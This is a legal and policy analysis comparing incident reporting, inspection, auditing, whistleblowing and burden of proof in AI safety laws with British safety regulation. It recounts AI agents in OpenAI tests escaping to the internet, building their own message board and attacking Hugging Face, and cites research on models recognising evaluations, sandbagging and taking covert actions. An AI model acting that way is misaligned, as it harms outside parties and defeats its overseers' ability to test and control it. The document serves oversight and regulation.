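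New York's final RAISE Act uses the same four categories but a much shorter deadline. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, a developer must report within 72 hours of learning facts that support a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so it can't gain time by delaying its investigation. Illinois sets the same deadline and requires developers to report to its emergency management agency and its Attorney General, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

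The first version of RAISE was closer to RIDDOR. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, it covered events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, such as a model acting without a user's request. Wharton's *SB 53* says that SB 1047 would also have required reports within 72 hours. The bill's author, Scott Wiener, believes it would have covered the Hugging Face incident.

The EU AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". It defines a serious incident by its results, so a near miss doesn't qualify. The results that count are death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The EU Code covers more incidents and sets specific deadlines. Its signatories have two days to report a disruption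 of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. Such a breach probably includes an attack like the one on Hugging Face, even if no one is injured.

An American law could borrow RIDDOR's method and list the dangerous occurrences that AI developers must report. Obvious entries would include an agent reaching a network that its developer meant to close off and a model disabling its monitoring. A small office could easily read a short report on each of the 80 or so losses of control that California alleges against OpenAI, though developers might object that they would have to report constantly. The bigger problem is that such lists are based on experience, so they can miss new kinds of incident. Few people would have thought to include a message board that agents had built for themselves, although the agents'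 access to the internet would have triggered a report anyway.

Other developers may learn little from the reports that companies file. California exempts these reports from public records requests, and CalMatters (2025) notes that even the versions the legislature and governor receive may omit trade secrets. From 2027 the state will publish an anonymised yearly summary. With so few developers, it will be hard to hide which company had an incident without leaving out details that would help the others prevent one.

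SB 53 also has a reporting duty that doesn't depend on an incident. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. This duty covers unreleased models, but a developer that saw no catastrophic risk in its agents' behaviour could leave that behaviour out.

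### Inspectors on site

Section 20 of Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 lets an inspector enter a workplace at any reasonable time, or at any time if the situation may be dangerous. The inspector can bring experts, order people to leave part of the site undisturbed, take samples and copy documents. Anyone who may have relevant information must answer the inspector's questions and sign a declaration that the answers are true. Prosecutors can't use those answers as evidence against the person who gave them, which makes it safer for an employee to admit, for example, to ignoring an alarm.

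Since the late 1970s, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, usually at least two per site. The operator must give them office space and the same access to the plant as regular employees, and staff may not warn one another that an inspector is coming. An inspector who is there every day can learn what normal operation looks like and notice when something changes.

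Even so, resident inspectors can miss problems if they don't look in the right place or don't understand what they see. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, leaking boric acid ate through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold in the pressure. Workers found the hole in 2002, after the corrosion had gone on for years with inspectors on site.

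The AI Office's powers work mostly at a distance. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can demand documents and information from a provider, and it was already sending such requests in August 2026. If that information isn't enough, or if its scientific panel of independent experts warns of a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the Office evaluate a model itself. Christoph says it can appoint experts to do this and request access to the model, including its source code. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues". A provider that refuses a formal request or answers it inaccurately can be fined.

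Access to a model helps an expert find out what the model can do, but reveals little about whether staff ignored an alert. The AI Office needs internal records to establish that, and it has to know enough to ask for them. In June 2026 nobody outside OpenAI could have requested documents about the agents' message board, because nobody outside knew it existed. Article 91 also puts the duty to answer on the provider, whereas a British inspector can question the engineer who was on call.

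SB 53 gives no one the right to enter a developer's premises or test its models. California's Attorney General can issue subpoenas, but needs a reason to start investigating. Under the first version of RAISE, New York's Attorney General could have read each developer's safety protocol without redactions, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final version lets developers redact what they publish, as SB 53 does, and requires them to keep the full text for five years.

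### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, committed his company to having outside evaluators work inside it, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. This sounds like resident inspection. Such evaluators could see unreleased models and failed tests, which Article 55 may not cover.

How useful outside investigations are will depend on who decides what they examine. When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, although its staff had noticed irregular activity in May. Mission Local reports that the investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively the company had investigated and fixed the problem. Those questions matter most under a duty of reasonable care. A nuclear inspector would not need a plant operator's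 permission to ask such questions, and would report to the government.

A developer could make its promise to give evaluators access more binding by writing it into its safety framework. California's Attorney General could then sue the developer if it broke the promise. The developer could still drop the promise by revising the framework, but it would have to do so openly.

### Auditors and who pays them

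Illinois is the only state that requires frontier developers to have independent audits. From 1 January 2028, large developers must hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance with SB 315. They must publish a "high-level summary" within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report and give the full version to the state's emergency agency or Attorney General on request, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. A developer that skips the audit risks a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The state must also designate any federal rules that are at least as strict, and developers could then comply with those instead of having the Illinois audit, according to Morrison Foerster.

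In California, SB 1047 would have required annual audits, and an earlier draft of SB 53 would have done so from 2030. The state now has a registry of AI auditors instead, under AB 1405. The registry can help developers find auditors and help the state track who is doing this work, but it doesn't require developers to hire one.

Illinois bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. The ban presumably doesn't cover the audit fee, since otherwise no one could be hired as an auditor. The auditor will therefore depend on the developer for next year's contract, an arrangement that has caused serious trouble in other industries. In 2018 the Brazilian branch of the German testing company TÜV SÜD, hired by the mine owner Vale, certified that a dam holding mining waste at Brumadinho was stable. The dam collapsed in January 2019 and killed 270 people.

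The best evidence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain factories had to pay private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes how the state's regulator changed this system for about half of 473 plants. The regulator assigned their auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Under the old system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution.

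Illinois could copy most of this. Its emergency agency could choose the auditors and charge developers for them, much as New York will charge developers for its new AI office. Checking the auditors' work would be harder. A second inspector can measure a factory's emissions again, but two honest experts might disagree about whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. Few people are qualified to do these audits, and many of them have worked for the companies they would be judging.

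Even a strict auditor can't make up for a weak framework, because a company that promised very little may pass easily.

### Employees who speak up

American workers can ask OSHA to inspect their workplace without their employer learning who complained. OSHA must inspect if it finds reasonable grounds to believe there is a serious violation or an imminent danger. The law also prohibits retaliation, but a worker has only 30 days to file a complaint about it and then depends on the Labor Department to sue.

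SB 53 strengthens an employee's case against retaliation. Once the employee shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, for example, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. The employee can sue directly and may recover legal fees. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports with directors and officers every quarter.

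However, these rules protect only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The legislature removed protections for contractors before passing the bill, and other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 also doesn't require the Attorney General to investigate a report. New York's Act has no whistleblower protections, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* points out.

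The AI Office has a whistleblower tool open to contractors as well as employees. They can submit a report through a secure inbox and answer follow-up questions without revealing who they are, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*. Anonymity is probably the tool's most valuable feature for an engineer in San Francisco, whom European employment law is unlikely to protect.

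Victims have weaker reporting channels. The AI Office's general complaints tool doesn't cover model providers' duties under Articles 53 to 55, and its separate channel for those duties is open only to companies that build products on the provider's model. If one firm's AI agents attacked another company's servers, the victim might not be able to use either channel. In California, any member of the public can report a critical safety incident through the state's online portal, but the state doesn't have to review these reports.

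### The Hugging Face incident under each law

The deadline for reporting the incident to an authority would have depended on what OpenAI had to know before the reporting period began. OpenAI discovered on 5 July that agents had taken control of an internal system, and on 20 July it connected its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. The table shows each law's deadline counted from both dates, as if every law had been in force and had covered the models involved.

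| Rule | Who receives the report | Would the incident count? | Deadline from 5 July | Deadline from 20 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | The state says no; the deception category might apply | 20 July | 4 August |
| RAISE Act, first version | Attorney General and the state's homeland security division | Probably | 8 July | 23 July |
| RAISE Act, final version | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Only as deception | 8 July | 23 July |
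| SB 315 | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | Probably only as deception | 8 July | 23 July |
| EU Code | AI Office | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach | 10 July | 25 July |

A report on 8 July would have reached New York or Illinois a day after OpenAI resumed its cyber tests and three days before the agents began their attack. To prevent the attack, an official would have had to read the report immediately, understand it and persuade OpenAI to stop the tests again, which is a lot to expect of a new office. But the report would have recorded what OpenAI knew before the attack, which would help anyone who later had to prove that OpenAI had been careless.

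If the clock started on 20 July, every deadline fell after OpenAI's public statement of 21 July. KQED reported that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities about the incident.

An enforcer would have learned little in time through the other channels. The AI Office could not make formal demands until 2 August, and Illinois audits are more than a year away. An embedded evaluator with access to the test logs might have found the message board in May if the company had let the evaluator look at that test.

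An employee could have acted earliest. The team that saw agents using the message board in late May could have reported it through OpenAI's internal channel. The leaders who handled the 5 July alert might then have known about it, unless the report was still waiting for the next quarterly briefing. A team member could also have gone to the Attorney General, but SB 53 would have protected that person only if their job involved managing the risk of critical safety incidents and they had reasonable cause to believe that OpenAI was breaking the Act or creating a "specific and substantial danger" of catastrophe. With no known victim in late May, many employees would have doubted that they had enough evidence.

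## Proving a breach before anyone is harmed

When an OpenAI team noticed in late May 2026 that agents had reached the internet without permission, nobody knew of a victim. An official trying to act that week would have had to show that OpenAI was breaking the law without evidence of an injury or a damaged server. British safety inspectors regularly face this task, and the Health and Safety at Work Act makes it easier. Under the Act, exposing people to risk is itself an offence, and once the prosecution has proved the risk, the defendant has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

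### Risk as the offence

In the early 1990s, inspectors found the bacteria that cause legionnaires' disease in two cooling towers belonging to the Science Museum in London. Nobody had caught the disease, and the museum's trustees argued that the prosecution had not shown any actual risk to the public. In *R v Board of Trustees of the Science Museum* (1993), the Court of Appeal upheld their conviction under section 3, the duty to people who are not employees. The court interpreted "risk" as a possibility of danger. Lord Justice Steyn added that the museum's narrower reading would make the section harder to enforce and weaken a central part of the Act.

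*R v Chargot* (2008) did involve the death of a worker, Shaun Riley, who was driving a dumper truck on a construction site in 2003 when it tipped over and buried him under its load of soil. According to the law firm CMS's *R v Chargot*, there were no witnesses, and investigators found various shortcomings but never established the precise cause. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld the convictions. The prosecution had to prove only "a risk of injury arising from a state of affairs at work", according to WLR Daily's *R v Chargot (trading as Contract Services) and others* (2008). It did not have to identify the specific things the employer had done wrong.

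American law is stricter with the enforcer. Since *National Realty*, OSHA has had to name the step that the employer should have taken.

Two more British companies defended themselves by blaming others for a fatal accident. A worker at Tangerine Confectionery died while trying to unblock a sweet-making machine, and the company blamed the worker's inexplicable decision not to isolate the machine first. A man picking litter for the waste company Veolia died after a lorry hit the van behind him, and Veolia blamed bad driving. The Court of Appeal rejected both arguments in 2011. McManus and Balysz explain in *Sweet tangerine* (2011) that causing the accident is not part of the offence, although it can affect the sentence. Veal, whose law firm acted in both cases, concludes in *Controlled risks* that an accident matters only as evidence that a risk existed, and that prosecutors may have other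 evidence.

If a similar offence had covered AI developers and damage to computer systems, a prosecutor could have started with the facts that the agents in OpenAI's tests were good at breaking into computers and could reach the internet. The prosecutor would not have needed to know which alert the staff had misjudged, or why.

### Real and fanciful risks

The offence requires a real risk. In *R v Porter* (2008), a three-year-old boy at a private school in North Wales jumped from the fourth of a flight of brick steps, a drop of 22.5 inches, and injured his head. He caught MRSA in hospital and died. A jury convicted the headmaster of exposing pupils to risk, but the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction. According to Personnel Today, it held that a risk must be "real as opposed to fanciful or hypothetical". Children had played on the steps every day for years without a similar accident, the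 steps were properly built, and the headmaster's own risk assessment had found nothing unusual about them.

A developer would certainly cite *Porter*, since millions of people have used advanced AI models for several years without a catastrophe. But the steps in *Porter* stayed the same from year to year, whereas each new model can do things that earlier ones couldn't. A few years without a catastrophe are also weak evidence about rare events. If a catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the chance of getting through n years without one is 0.999ⁿ. That falls to 5% only after about 3,000 years, so a much shorter record can't rule out a risk of this size.

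The weight the court gave to the headmaster's risk assessment is more troubling, because a developer might benefit from a superficial assessment that found no danger. The *Tangerine* ruling reduces this problem. The court accepted that a jury may ask whether a risk was foreseeable, but only the general kind of danger has to be foreseeable, not the way the accident happened. It also held that employers must "think deliberately about things which are not obvious", so a developer that had barely looked for a danger would struggle to rely on not having found it.

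### The reverse burden

Section 40 of the Act makes the defendant prove that "it was not reasonably practicable to do more than was in fact done". The standard of proof is the balance of probabilities, meaning more likely than not. In an ordinary criminal trial, the prosecution would have to prove the opposite beyond reasonable doubt.

*Davies v HSE* (2002) tested whether this is fair. Mr Davies ran a plant hire firm, and a reversing digger crushed one of his subcontractors to death. He argued that the reverse burden violated the presumption of innocence. The Court of Appeal conceded that a jury could now convict someone while it still had a reasonable doubt, but it upheld the section. The Court of Appeal's *AH Ltd & Anor, R. v* (2021) summarises its reasons:

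- Employers choose to enter a regulated activity, usually for profit, and accept the controls that come with it.
- The prosecution must still prove that the defendant owed the duty and that the safety standard was not met.
- The defendant knows what precautions it took and why.
- Otherwise the trial would focus on what the regulator thought should have been done, and in complicated cases the defendant might have the only relevant expertise.
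- The defendant did not face prison.

The last reason no longer holds, because individuals have faced up to two years in prison since a change in the law in 2008. The House of Lords still approved *Davies* when it decided *Chargot*. The 2021 case was another attempt to overturn *Davies*. A nursing home company and one of its directors were awaiting trial over the death of a resident scalded in a bath. Their lawyers argued that HSE had ample powers to investigate, that both sides nearly always call experts, and that nobody should go to prison while a jury doubts their guilt. The court refused permission to appeal, mainly because *Chargot* bound it, so it did not have to answer these points in full.

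The argument about expertise is even stronger for frontier AI than for plant hire, since often the only people who have studied an unreleased model work for the company that made it. The argument about knowledge is weaker. Mr Davies could find out what it would have cost to have someone guide the digger, but no developer knows how likely its model is to cause a catastrophe, and requiring proof in court won't change that. A reverse burden here mainly determines which side loses when nobody knows the answer. It seems fair that the company that chose to take the risk should lose, but the rule will sometimes punish a developer whose precautions were adequate.

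HSE's *Proving the offence* advises British prosecutors to present evidence of what the employer could have done, rather than rely on section 40 alone, because they may not be able to introduce it after closing their case. This evidence also matters at sentencing, because the sentence depends partly on how far the employer fell short.

No American AI law described so far makes a developer prove that its precautions were good enough. SB 53 shifts the burden of proof to the developer only in retaliation cases. A state could probably do the same for civil penalties for unsafe conduct without much constitutional difficulty, because the presumption of innocence protects criminal defendants.

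### What SB 1047 would have allowed before harm

SB 1047 was closer to British law before it was amended in August 2024. The July version would have let California's Attorney General seek penalties for a breach even if it had hurt no one. Anthropic objected that month that the state should hold companies responsible for actual catastrophes instead of enforcing its own view of good precautions beforehand. In mid-August, the Assembly's Appropriations Committee passed the bill with amendments that gave Anthropic much of what it wanted on this point.

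The version of the bill that the California Legislature passed allowed penalties against developers for unsafe conduct only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, harm to property or theft, or if it "constitutes an imminent risk or threat to public safety". The bill did not define "imminent", which ordinarily means about to happen. The federal workplace safety statute defines an imminent danger as one that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious injury immediately, or before the usual enforcement procedures could remove it. A California court might have adopted a similar definition.

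The violation itself also had to be the threat, so the Attorney General would have had to prove that the developer breached a duty, that this breach endangered the public, and that the danger was imminent. Releasing a model that gave working instructions for a biological weapon would probably have met this test, since anyone could have used it the same day. A poor safety protocol for a model still in training would almost certainly not have met it, even if the protocol made a disaster two years later much more likely.

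The bill set no minimum amount of harm or theft, so the other conditions were easier to meet than they look. In the Hugging Face incident, agents downloaded private code, which might have counted as theft or misappropriation of property. The state would still have had to prove that OpenAI broke one of the bill's duties, which concerned far greater harms, and that this breach led to the theft.

A separate clause let the Attorney General ask for an injunction or a declaration without showing harm or imminent danger. Before anything went wrong, a judge could have declared a protocol inadequate or ordered the developer to fix it, though after *LabMD* an order to fix it would have had to specify the fix. So the August amendments removed the financial penalty in most cases where dangerous conduct had not yet hurt anyone, but the state could still intervene. Losing the penalty still mattered, because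 a developer that expects nothing worse than an order to improve has less reason to improve before the order comes.

The state doesn't have to show actual or imminent harm to enforce SB 53, but the law doesn't impose a duty of reasonable care either. The state can seek penalties when a developer fails to publish, report, follow a framework or tell the truth.

When no one has been injured, an enforcer can try to prove that a developer ran an unreasonable risk, departed from its own framework or a code, skipped an assessment or monitoring step, or misdescribed its safeguards. Each of these claims requires different evidence, and not every law allows all four.

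### An unreasonable risk

To prove that a risk was unreasonable, the enforcer needs evidence of how likely the harm was, how bad it would have been, and what a further safeguard would have cost, but only the cost is likely to be well known.

Suppose a model might cause a catastrophe with losses of $100 billion, and informed experts put the yearly probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. The expected loss is then between $1 million and $100 million a year. A safeguard that would remove the risk costs $20 million a year.

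Under the Hand formula, the developer needs the safeguard if the expected loss is more than $20 million, which means a probability of harm above 1 in 5,000. If a British court set gross disproportion at ten to one, that threshold would fall to 1 in 50,000.

| Yearly probability | Expected yearly loss | Safeguard cost ÷ expected loss | Hand formula | Tenfold disproportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $1 million | 20 | Not required | Not required |
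| 1 in 50,000 | $2 million | 10 | Not required | Borderline |
| 1 in 5,000 | $20 million | 1 | Borderline | Required |
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 million | 0.2 | Required | Required |

Both thresholds fall within the range over which experts honestly disagree. The British threshold is near the bottom of that range, so the British rule would require the safeguard under most of the estimates. If the safeguard removed only half the risk, both thresholds would double, and the experts would also have to argue about how effective it is.

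The burden of proof could easily decide a case like this. Suppose the state's expert put the probability at 1 in 5,000 and a respectable expert for the developer put it at 1 in 50,000. The state might well lose if it had to prove under the Hand formula that the probability was above 1 in 5,000, but on the same evidence the developer might well lose if it had to prove that the probability was below 1 in 50,000.

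An enforcer can avoid much of this dispute by choosing cases about cheap precautions. A safeguard that costs $500,000 a year and removes the same risk is worth having even if the probability is only 1 in 100,000. A monitor that stops a test when an agent reaches the internet may be that cheap, and the state could then focus on why the developer didn't use one.

A British asbestos prosecution shows how little a precise probability of harm may matter at trial. During demolition work at a school, the contractor Squibb disturbed asbestos and exposed its own workers and others, including children, to the risk of inhaling fibres. According to the judgment published by The National Archives, Squibb didn't dispute the exposure, so the trial was about whether it had done everything reasonably practicable, and the jury convicted. SHP reports that at sentencing, a defence expert put the risk of anyone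 dying at less than 1 in 1,000. But doctors have known for decades that asbestos kills people, and contractors know how to control it, whereas a jury in an AI case would have much less established knowledge to rely on.

### What model evaluations can prove

Most evidence about how dangerous a model is will come from evaluations, which test what it can do or how it tends to behave. They are better at proving that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. A model that breaks into a test network can break into networks of that kind, but one that fails might have succeeded with better tools, more time or a more skilled user.

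After a clear positive result, a court would still need to know how likely someone is to misuse the ability, how likely the model is to use it unprompted, and whether the developer's safeguards would have stopped either. The enforcer should also test the same version of the model, with the same tools and safeguards. SB 1047's requirement to keep records detailed enough to repeat the tests would have helped both the state and any developer with good results.

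Models can also behave differently when they are being tested. Joe Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from those of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for the human baseline. Recognising a test doesn't prove that a model will change its behaviour, but *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, found evidence that models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules, when their reasoning showed more awareness of being tested.

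Tests of ability can mislead as well. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), Teun van der Weij and colleagues instructed models to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects and found that their general performance held up. The experiment shows that models can do this when instructed, but it doesn't show that the behaviour is common.

Volkswagen caused a similar problem for regulators when it installed software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring cars' emissions on the road. An enforcer could similarly compare an AI model's test results with records of how it behaved in real work, but would have to get those records from the developer. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software deliberately, but a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone at the company intending it. A good result from such a model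 is weak evidence that it is safe, but it would be unfair to treat the result as evidence of dishonesty unless the developer knew about the problem and hid it.

### A broken framework or code

If a developer promised to take a precaution and didn't, the state may not need to estimate any probabilities. Under SB 53, a large developer's failure to follow its own framework is itself a violation. To establish a violation, the Attorney General needs the version of the framework in force at the time, proof that the condition for the promise was met, and records of what the developer did.

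An attempt to prove that a developer broke its promise can fail because the promise is ambiguous or the developer has revised it. The promise may depend on a condition that the developer judges for itself, such as whether a model has reached a "high" level of some ability. The crucial passage may also be missing from the published version, because SB 53 allows redactions.

A code of practice is harder for a single company to rewrite than its own document. But a case based on the EU Code could still depend on the provider's own document, because each signatory sets its own acceptable levels of risk.

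### A missing step

Proving that a required step never happened can be fairly easy. If the law requires a risk assessment before release, the enforcer can ask for the assessment and check its date. If the developer can't produce one, a court can infer that it didn't do one. The AI Office could use this approach under Article 55.

A developer that did a poor assessment is harder to catch than one that did none. British regulations deal with this by requiring an employer's risk assessment to be "suitable and sufficient". SB 53 sets no comparable standard, so a developer could run a few easy tests and truthfully publish a summary of them. The enforcer might then have to show what better testing would have found, which requires experts and probably access to the model.

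Monitoring raises the same difficulty. OpenAI's on-call staff considered the 27 June alert, so the state could not claim that nobody was watching. It would have to argue that the staff judged badly, which would require proving how dangerous the situation looked at the time. The state might have a stronger case about what happened after the late May sighting, if OpenAI's own procedures required the team to tell the leaders who later handled the 5 July alert.

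### Misdescribed safeguards

The state can also compare what a developer told the public with what it did. If a company announces that a person reviews every serious alert, but its logs show that nobody opened half of them, the Attorney General doesn't have to prove how much monitoring would have been enough. The FTC also made this kind of claim against Wyndham, because the hotel company's privacy policy had promised standard protections such as firewalls.

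The evidence is mostly documents: the public statement, the internal records that contradict it, and messages showing who knew. An honest mistake may fall under SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Vague claims, such as that a company "takes safety seriously", are also hard to disprove. And a developer that openly admits its safeguards are weak has not misled anyone, however dangerous its model is.

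### The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking it. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "high" cybersecurity category in the company's Preparedness Framework, its system for classifying risks before release (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

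The framework calls for special safeguards to prevent models with high cyber risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before releasing the model. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that its wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI had explained in the safety report published with the model that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI believed that the model lacked this ability and was confident that the company had complied with SB 53.

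The state would have two points to prove, and the first is what the framework required. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. If a court agreed with him, OpenAI's explanation would look like a change to the framework made at the moment of release. SB 53 lets developers revise their frameworks openly, but a clarification in a safety report may not count as such a revision.

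If OpenAI's reading is right, the state would have to prove that the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this, and it relied on its internal experts and on proxy evaluations, which measure related abilities. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The state could also quote OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), which advertises the model's ability to take on "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution". This seems to count against OpenAI, although a long-running task can be supervised, and a product description may use words differently from a risk framework.

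Because the test is uncertain and the definition is disputed, the burden of proof would matter a great deal. Under SB 53, the state would normally bear it, and OpenAI's admission that its tests were only proxies would not prove that the model was autonomous. If the burden were reversed, the same admission would seriously weaken OpenAI's case.

The other approaches look weaker on these facts. SB 53 does not ban unreasonable risk. OpenAI says it completed its full testing and governance process, and the main complaint was about safeguards, not missing tests. A claim that OpenAI misdescribed its compliance would be harder to make because it published its interpretation along with the model, which suggests good faith even if the interpretation was wrong.

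In February, California's Attorney General would not comment, even on whether there was an investigation. The state would not have to prove an injury in this dispute, so it could bring a case before the model causes one.

### The reward for vague frameworks

Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation embarrassing because SB 53 asks for so little. Other developers' lawyers will have noticed that the Midas Project had a case only because OpenAI's framework called for particular safeguards, and the easiest way to avoid such an accusation is to promise less, or more vaguely.

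Courts could reduce this incentive to write vaguely by interpreting an ambiguous promise against the company that wrote it, as they often do with insurance policies. OpenAI would then have gained nothing from the unclear sentence. But courts usually resolve doubts about a penalty in the defendant's favour. A developer could also respond by writing a clear framework that promised almost nothing.

Legislators can require more detailed frameworks, as New York has done and SB 1047 would have done. This makes frameworks less vague but doesn't stop developers from setting low standards. A general duty of care addresses both problems, because an empty framework is then evidence of poor care. SB 1047 would have let a court compare a developer's protocol with those of its competitors, which is much easier than estimating the probability of a catastrophe. The comparison would have been less useful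 if every developer had adopted the same vague language.

A legislature could also apply the rule in section 17 of the British Act, which currently covers codes that HSE has approved, to a developer's own framework. A developer that departed from its framework would not automatically be in violation, but it would have to prove that it had protected people equally well in some other way. Detailed promises would then be less dangerous to make, because a company could replace a bad one with something equally protective. Under this rule, if a court had agreed with Calvin about the wording in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, OpenAI would have had to show that the model was as safe without the extra safeguards as with them. Its main evidence would have been the proxy tests.

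## Safety inspectorates and attorneys general as enforcers

Only California's Attorney General could have sued OpenAI over the alleged SB 53 breach involving GPT-5.3-Codex. An attorney general is a state's chief lawyer, who enforces many laws with a staff of mostly lawyers. In Britain, specialist inspectorates enforce safety duties. They inspect companies, advise them, order changes and prosecute.

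| | British safety inspectorate | American state attorney general |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing inside a firm | Can visit and question staff without suspecting a breach | Issues subpoenas during an investigation and gets broader access after suing |
| Judging technical evidence | Employs its own specialists | Hires experts, then has to persuade a judge or jury |
| Ordering a change at once | Can ban a dangerous activity on the spot | Has to ask a court for an emergency order |
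| Negotiating | Advises companies routinely, often before any breach | Negotiates settlements, usually under threat of a lawsuit |
| Going to court | Prosecutes under safety law | Sues under many laws, including very general ones |
| Withstanding political pressure | Ministers control its budget but not its cases | Usually elected, so independent of the governor but not of voters |

### Orders that take effect immediately

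An HSE inspector who believes that an activity risks serious personal injury can ban it with a prohibition notice. The ban can start immediately, and the inspector doesn't have to prove that anyone broke the law. A company can appeal to a tribunal but normally has to obey in the meantime, and ignoring the notice is a crime. For less urgent breaches, an inspector can issue an improvement notice, which gives the company at least 21 days to fix the problem.

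Inspectors sometimes make mistakes. In 2013 they decided that corrosion had made the stairways to the helicopter deck on one of Chevron's North Sea platforms unsafe, and served a prohibition notice. Chevron later had the metal tested, and it was strong enough. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that a tribunal could consider those test results even though the inspectors hadn't had them, and the notice was cancelled. British law therefore lets inspectors act before a tribunal reviews their decision and corrects any mistakes.

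The power to suspend tests would have been useful after 5 July 2026, when OpenAI found that its agents had taken control of an internal system. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests two days later. An inspector could have kept them suspended until the company showed that the agents could no longer reach the internet. If the inspector had been wrong, OpenAI would have lost some testing time. HSE's existing power wouldn't have been enough, because it covers injuries to people, not break-ins to computers.

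The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has even more control because nobody can run a British nuclear site without its licence. It can require an operator to get its consent before moving between stages of work, and can order a plant to shut down. In 2018 the energy company EDF found more cracks than it had expected in the graphite core of a reactor at Hunterston B in Scotland. The reactor stayed shut for more than two years while EDF argued that it could restart safely and ONR's specialists examined the argument. ONR then allowed the reactor to run for about six months.

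An AI regulator could require similar consent before a developer starts a large training run or gives a new model access to the internet. But ONR could draw on decades of research into how graphite ages, and it could ask EDF how many cracks a reactor's graphite core could tolerate. An AI inspector would have no comparable number, so it might delay a safe model for months or approve a dangerous one.

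### Staff and caseload

In the mid-2020s, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) had about 1,000 inspectors. Each year it made around 13,000 planned inspections and completed about 250 prosecutions, winning more than nine in ten. Britain has well over a million businesses with employees. Local councils inspect most of the shops and offices, but each year HSE can still visit only a small fraction of the workplaces it covers.

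The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation has about 700 staff for some 35 licensed sites, or 20 per site, and recovers most of its costs from the industry. At the same ratio, an inspectorate for a dozen frontier developers would need about 240 people. A government could afford that, and developers could pay for it. Recruiting the staff would be harder, because AI companies can offer the same specialists several times a civil servant's salary.

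Ministers cannot legally tell HSE how to enforce the law in a particular case, but they can weaken the regulator by cutting its funding and inspections. The government cut HSE's grant by nearly half in the decade after 2010, and in 2011 it told HSE to make about 11,000 fewer planned inspections a year. These cuts benefited anyone who disliked being inspected, without a minister having to intervene on behalf of a particular company.

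### A randomised trial of inspections

Inspectorates cost money and annoy businesses, so it matters whether their visits make people safer. This is hard to measure because inspectors usually visit the most dangerous workplaces, often just after an accident. Injuries might have fallen afterwards even without an inspection, because the workplace had just had an unusually bad year.

David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson avoided this problem in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (*Science*, 2012). Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, chose some of its inspections at random within high-hazard industries. The researchers matched 409 workplaces inspected this way with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen, and compared the two groups' claims for workers' compensation, the insurance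 that pays for injuries at work.

Injury rates at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4% compared with the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers estimated the saving at about $355,000 per workplace over five years. They found no sign that inspections reduced employment, sales, credit ratings or companies' chances of survival.

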